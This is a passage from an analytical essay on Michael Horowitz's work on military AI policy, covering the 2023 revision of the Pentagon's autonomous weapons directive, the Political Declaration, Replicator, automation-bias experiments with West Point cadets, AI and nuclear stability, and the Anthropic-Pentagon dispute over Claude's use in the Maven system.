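| Supervised defensive systems | Exempt only with people on site | Also exempt when they defend a base from elsewhere or protect uncrewed craft |
| Standard for testing | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
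| Starting a review | No clear contact | Requests go to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office |
| Waiver for urgent need | Three senior officials ask the deputy secretary | Any one of four officials can ask |

Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. The definition of an autonomous weapon and the phrase about human judgment stayed essentially the same, which supports his claim. But some of the changes matter. The Navy no longer needed senior approval to put a supervised Aegis air defense system on an uncrewed ship. The new rule on modified weapons tightened the policy, and Scharre called it "particularly consequential".

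Horowitz told CSIS that the revision was mostly a matter of good governance. He said people outside the Pentagon suspected it of building killer robots in the basement, while some people inside thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. In February 2021, for example, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that policy required a person in the decision to fire. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* uses his remark to show that even military leaders misunderstood the directive.

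The directive was also due for review whether or not Horowitz took the job. Lauren Kahn, a frequent coauthor of Horowitz's, points out in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that Pentagon rules require the department to update, renew or cancel a directive within ten years, and that this term ran out at the end of 2022. Much of the new material reflects decisions other people had made since 2012, such as the department's AI ethics principles of 2020.

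Horowitz's scholarship comes closest to the revision on definitions. In 2016 he complained that "select and engage" could describe an ordinary homing missile. The new version keeps those words but defines the "specific target group" that an operator may choose for a semi-autonomous weapon. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A weapon like Israel's Harpy is therefore autonomous if its operator sends it to look for a type of radar. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the document. He also writes that the term had caused considerable confusion, so the department had reason to define it even without Horowitz's article.

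Kahl told Krueger that Horowitz had helped draft one of the first Pentagon directives on autonomous weapons during a fellowship there in 2013. Deputy Secretary Ash Carter had already signed the original Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012, so Horowitz could not have helped write it during a 2013 fellowship, though he might have worked on how to apply it. His documented role is in the 2023 revision.

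### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch, which cofounded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the new geographic limits but called the 2023 directive inadequate. It objected mainly that the Pentagon still ruled nothing out. Senior officials could approve a weapon that chose people as targets, and the deputy secretary could waive the review in an emergency. The group counted more than 70 countries that wanted a treaty with outright prohibitions.

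The group also objected that nobody had defined an "appropriate" level of human judgment or said who would decide what it was. It objected too that the drafters had removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official defended the removal at a briefing, saying the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The drafters had also redefined an "unintended engagement", which used to mean force that damaged people or objects the operators did not mean to target and now meant force used against them. Human Rights Watch feared that testers would no longer look for weapons that hit the right target but wrecked civilian infrastructure nearby. The official said the department had meant to broaden the term.

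Outsiders could not check how the review worked in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no program combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any program that did had received a waiver. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons.

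In the CSIS interview, Horowitz responded to worries about safety by saying that no one wants the Pentagon's weapons to work more than the Pentagon does. "A weapon system that isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work," he said. He called approval by so many senior officials a "huge bureaucratic lift" and took it as a sign of how seriously the department treated the risk.

This reply repeats his 2016 argument, which his 2021 report with Scharre had already weakened. Armed forces are most likely to neglect safety when they feel pressed, and the directive allows waivers in cases of "urgent military need". It also requires officials only to reduce failures to "acceptable levels" while accomplishing the mission, and a commander may accept a failure rate that people living near the target would not. The reply does not address the view of many campaigners that a machine should never choose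 to kill a person, however reliable it is.

### The Political Declaration

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that it asked other states to endorse. Horowitz connects his research more directly to this document than to any of the others. Horowitz (2024), in *Catching Up with PWH Faculty Director Michael C. Horowitz*, said that one of the declaration's inspirations was an article he wrote with a Perry World House research fellow and Penn alum after a workshop there.

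Horowitz did not name the article. The description fits Kahn, who graduated from Penn in 2019 and has written several papers with him. One is their 2020 article on confidence-building measures, but it has a third author, Mahoney, so Horowitz may have meant another.

The declaration resembles what Horowitz was writing at the time. It is a non-binding code of conduct, one of the ideas in his 2021 report with Scharre, and it commits states to the laws of war and to proper testing. The version that states began to endorse in November 2023 also calls for training to reduce automation bias, one of his main subjects.

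However, the United States had been moving this way before he arrived. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct in multilateral talks on autonomous weapons but, according to Human Rights Watch, won little support. Horowitz told CSIS that the declaration contained good governance measures of the kind Pentagon policy already set out in detail. Krueger writes that Horowitz was the declaration's author, while Horowitz described it as a collaboration across the government. He probably played a large part in drafting it, though his colleagues already favored its general form.

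Another of the 2021 ideas, a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, was in the February text but not in the November one. By then the United States had made its own commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France had joined it in a public statement in 2022. Horowitz said American commanders had been implying such a policy for years.

The declaration left out the more ambitious ideas from 2021, such as an incidents agreement and off-limits areas, which need rivals to take part. Horowitz counted 51 endorsing states in January 2024, and the State Department listed 58 on November 27, 2024. That list included Britain, Ukraine and Israel, but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The declaration was therefore limited as a confidence-building measure, since most of the governments that endorsed it were ones the United States had little reason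 to fear.

### Replicator and precise mass

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks started the Replicator initiative in 2023 to show that the Pentagon could field new technology quickly and in large numbers. She chose "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning drones and other craft cheap enough to lose, as its first project. The goal was to field several thousand within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025.

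Explaining the idea to CSIS, Horowitz said that militaries used to think they had to choose between precision and mass, but now needed "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. He later used the phrase often. It develops a suggestion in his 2018 article that countries might compete on numbers again.

Replicator was Hicks's program, and the Defense Innovation Unit ran it. Horowitz's office helped identify the most important capabilities and checked that the chosen systems suited a strategy focused on China. He named two other causes: the rapid progress of commercial AI and the war in Ukraine, where both sides were already using such weapons at scale. Anyone following that war could have reached the same conclusion without reading his article.

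In January 2024 Horowitz said that Replicator was on track. By August 2025, according to press reports, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems rather than the thousands it had planned. The work then passed to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command. The shortfall is awkward for a program meant to prove that the department could move fast, but it fits well with adoption-capacity theory, since even cheap hardware spreads slowly through an organization that is slow to buy it and unsure how to use it.

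### Under the Trump administration

Baker predicted in 2025 that the new administration would keep much of what Horowitz's team had put in place, because both parties wanted faster adoption. She was largely right about speed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum in January 2026 calling for an "AI-first" fighting force. The Pentagon also began requiring companies to allow it "any lawful use" of their models, which led to its dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

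On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but it does not mention human judgment over the use of force, the central phrase in both earlier versions of the directive.

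Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident to get allies to close their bases to American forces. He asked for answers by June 26.

In response to the general concern, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is close to the mistake Colonel Pelini made in 2021. The directive has never required a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, and Horowitz had revised it partly to make that clear.

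Horowitz was calmer than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the update did not worry him much because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that his team had written the 2023 version to accommodate new technology. But he also wanted Congress to pass a law putting humans at the center of decisions to use force, which went further than the policy he had defended, since the Pentagon can rewrite that policy by itself. A Senate defense bill under discussion that month would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that neither the bill nor the directive defined. The bill would also have turned some of the directive's testing rules into law.

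Other analysts wanted to change what the policy covers. The 2023 directive applies only to weapons, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as one. Horowitz's 2016 warning about software that plans campaigns concerned a related gap. The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met it.

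The Political Declaration received less attention. Trump's June order, which rescinded Biden's national security memorandum on AI, does not mention the declaration. The order's only provision on working with other countries calls for a strategy to engage allies about threats from foreign AI.

Precise mass has done much better. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does. Planners want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, but a new command of this kind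 needs authorization from Congress.

The same memo, dated November 30, gave the planners until December 4 to send the armed services directions on career fields for robotics. Nothing public connects Horowitz to the plan. But new career fields fit his idea of organizational capital much better than the budgets and offices he cited in 2024, because they affect whom a military recruits and promotes.

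## Back at Penn: trust in AI, nuclear risk and the Anthropic dispute, 2024 to 2026

Much of what Horowitz published around and after his return to Penn is about automation bias. He asked whether people can learn to trust AI the right amount and what might happen in a nuclear crisis if they don't.

### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people's background in AI affects their willingness to take its advice. *International Studies Quarterly* published the paper in 2024, but the survey dates from 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Polling firms surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only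 city dwellers.

Each person used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After they answered, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually offered an opinion, and they could keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn described the teammate either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in training, and they randomized whether its advice was right.

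People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it, and experience using it or programming. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that when an AI gave the advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They interpret the results to mean that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more judge it better.

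The percentages don't fully support this interpretation. They count good and bad advice together, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The least informed people also changed their answers more often than the best informed, so this measure alone gives little reason to call the least informed averse to AI and the best informed well calibrated. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, those with little background in AI were right about half the time when they changed an answer on its advice, while those with the most background were right nearly 70 percent of the time. But only 25 of roughly 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so few were real experts.

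People's deference also depended on how the adviser was described. They deferred most to a fully trained human analyst, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm. Those who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how well tested the algorithm was, so publishing test results may do little to persuade them.

### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn defended surveying the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of task, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. Horowitz later helped test that assumption, and it did not hold up well. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

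In the easier rounds, a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed the AI's wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the public sample did so in 9.0 percent. Cadets also took testing into account. Across all rounds, they changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time for a fully trained adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in training, while the public sample barely distinguished between the two.

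Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets started out better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right against 52 percent for the public. They all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test three years later, when chatbots were common. The gap remained after adjustments for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. In that analysis, however, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. This seems at odds with the earlier finding, though the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, not a curve. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and Kahn and colleagues want similar tests on sergeants and on mid-career and late-career officers.

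Both groups far more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice from the AI, which cadets did in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The cadets were therefore less prone to over-trust than the public, but about as prone to under-trust. Some of these rejections may reflect ordinary confidence in one's own answer. Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew disregarded a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

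### Three stages of trust

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) applies the idea of misplaced trust to nuclear weapons. He keeps his earlier prediction that states unsure of their second-strike capability will take more risks with automation, and adds that the danger also changes over time, as beliefs about a technology's performance become less accurate and then more accurate again.

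| Stage | Beliefs about the technology | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | People think it works better than it does | Officers accept a false warning of attack, or leaders take chances in a crisis because they overrate AI surveillance |
| Trust gap | It has improved, but people still doubt it | Armed forces reject a tool that could expose a false alarm or give leaders more time |
| Calibration | Beliefs roughly match performance | Accidents can still happen, but misplaced trust is least likely to cause them |

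Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous. An enemy might hack or deceive an algorithm that detects missile launches. If its operators thought it was nearly infallible, a future Stanislav Petrov might not question a false alarm. His example of the second stage is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Their caution probably hurt their army. He notes that a little distrust might still be useful in a missile warning center if it makes officers check an alarm.

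Horowitz uses the stages to argue that pessimists and optimists about AI and nuclear weapons are right about different periods. He also gives reasons to doubt some of the pessimists' predictions at any stage. For example, a mobile missile launcher may move after it is found but before a weapon reaches it. Most governments also want to keep tight control of their nuclear weapons, although he admits that Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo is a large exception. Autocrats may be more willing to automate, since they often distrust their soldiers and automation leaves fewer people who could disobey an order to launch.

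Horowitz concedes that he has no data to test any of this. States have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear systems, and he writes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one". He calls the model notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of hype and disappointment. The order of the stages also differs from that in his experiment with Kahn, where distrust came before over-trust.

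The final stage, calibrated trust, is the least plausible. People learn how far to trust a system by watching it succeed and fail, but an early-warning system may run for decades without meeting a real attack. Greater reliability may not prevent over-trust either, since a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn expected overconfidence to return, in a more stable form, once a technology matured. Horowitz changed this final stage to calibration in 2026 without explaining why.

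He mostly repeats his remedies from 2021, including better training, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems and a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. He is somewhat encouraged that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But, as in 2021, he expects the states most tempted to automate to be the most reluctant to sign.

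### The case against a race to general AI

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which Horowitz and Kahn published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025, addressed the economic and military competition with China. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match or exceed people at almost any mental task. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Donald Trump that AGI would arrive during Trump's second term, and a congressional commission had called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build it first. The usual argument for racing to build AGI is that it could improve itself, so the first country to have it would gain a lead that no rival could close.

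Horowitz and Kahn replied that researchers could not agree on what AGI is, so nobody knew where the race would end. They thought superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent and expected AI to develop step by step, as electricity and the combustion engine had. Nikolaus Otto built his engine in Germany in 1876, but the American company Ford became the dominant early carmaker through its innovations in production. This argument applies adoption-capacity theory to a whole economy, where whoever reorganizes around an invention gains the most.

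Horowitz and Kahn believed China understood this better than the United States did. China's AI Plus plan aimed for widespread use of AI across industries by 2027, and the country was already putting robots to work faster than the United States. They wanted Washington to teach public employees how to use AI and when to doubt it, modernize the government's data systems, and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially at the Pentagon. They still wanted officials to think about AGI, and noted that money for research and electricity would help with both goals. That same month RAND, a research organization, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of essays in a series that Horowitz helped edit.

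AI has since advanced faster than this work assumed. In his spring 2026 article, Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was also produced with AI and appeared the same month. AI was therefore settling major open problems about six years before the earliest date in the range Horowitz quoted, which falls around 2032.

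Horowitz used the survey to show that experts disagree, and did not base a forecast on it. But his conclusions depend on the pace of progress. He writes that rapid advances could make AI reliable sooner and so reduce the risk of nuclear accidents. They could also help an attacker find missiles and submarines, which would give a nervous state more reason to strike first. He discounted this danger partly because he expected it to be constrained by the limits of batteries, communications and weapons. Mathematical proofs do not remove those limits, but they make it harder to count on slow progress in software.

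Horowitz and Kahn's remark in their 2025 article that leading language models still suffered from "shallow reasoning" now looks outdated. Their argument about adoption remains more convincing. A computer can check a proof as soon as someone has written it in the right form, but a new military system has to get through procurement, testing and training, as the Replicator program showed. Their comparison of AI with electricity is more doubtful, because electricity could do none of the work that thousands of engineers and inventors spent decades doing to make it useful. If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, the leading country might gain an advantage greater than any electrical company could have. Horowitz and Kahn describe this possibility fairly, but pointing out that AGI has no agreed definition does little to answer it.

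### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In both 2018 and 2026, Horowitz limited his analysis to AI built for particular tasks. By early 2026, however, the US military was already using a general-purpose language model, Anthropic's Claude. It was part of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence for commanders and helps them choose and plan strikes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Horowitz said put it in the same class as the Chinese company Huawei.

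Horowitz thought Anthropic was right about the technology. In Schneider's *EMERGENCY POD*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk from the first week of the war with Iran that began on February 28, Horowitz said that the last thing anyone would do is put a model trained on "the slop of the internet" into a weapon. He said a military would instead use a specialized algorithm trained on narrow data. In another episode, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said it was hard to figure out how to test language models for uses in which mistakes can kill, and he doubted that a weapon based on one would pass the Pentagon's own review.

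Horowitz objected to Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what it covers. About 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons of some kind since the 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself once an operator switches it to automatic. He had made much the same complaint about proposed treaties in 2016. He had more sympathy for a distinction between models that run in a data center and models that run on the weapon. Autonomous weapons generally have to work without a data link, so a model in a data center could hardly control them, though it could still help a commander decide what to attack.

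As far as Horowitz knew, the Pentagon had never asked Anthropic for such a weapon. He called the quarrel one about personality and politics "masquerading as a dispute about policy", and he saw the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI as the clearest evidence. He also described a breakdown of trust over who decides how AI is used. In his account, the Pentagon thinks of AI like a missile, whose maker has no say over the targets, while Anthropic thinks of it as a service that its staff help to provide. He worried that the fight would scare other technology companies away from the Pentagon, which he thought had long been too slow to adopt AI.

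The courts have given some support to both parts of his account. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Control over a supplier's software was therefore a real policy question, even if personal hostility made the dispute worse. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

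Horowitz's confidence about weapons depends on the Pentagon obeying the law. He told Schneider that American law and treaties require human responsibility for every use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. When Schneider asked what good such rules are if leaders ignore them, Horowitz said that would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. The distinction is logical, but a company deciding which uses to permit still has to judge how its customer will behave. Human Rights Watch objects to machines choosing people as targets. That objection would apply even if the Pentagon followed every rule, and holding a commander responsible for the result does not resolve it.

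### Decision tools and the Minab strike

Horowitz worried more about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its recommendations too much than about a rogue drone swarm. Troops in the field have training, fixed procedures and their own lives at stake, but senior leaders may not have the same safeguards. On Schneider's podcast, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that teams in his war games eventually press the "I believe" button and accept whatever plan the AI recommends, because the situation has become too complex. Horowitz answered that training and standard procedures solve this problem, and he cited the West Point results. His answer is less reassuring about senior leaders, because he also worries that they may not get the training.

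Maven also reduces the number of people who take part in a decision. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000. With so few people handling so much information, each has less time to check any one target.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war with Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says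 he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

If over-reliance on AI contributed, the case would support Horowitz's view that decision tools deserve more attention than they get in debates about autonomous weapons. It would not show that senior leaders were the ones who trusted the system too much. Analysts may have had no current information to compare with what the screen showed, or their procedures may have required them to accept it. Kahn and colleagues would call such procedures an organizational failure, separate from any individual's automation bias, and their experiment could not have detected it. When they measured how often people followed wrong advice,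 they also excluded the rounds in which nobody could check the AI's answer against the picture. Their encouraging result about cadets may therefore not apply to a target list based on old intelligence.
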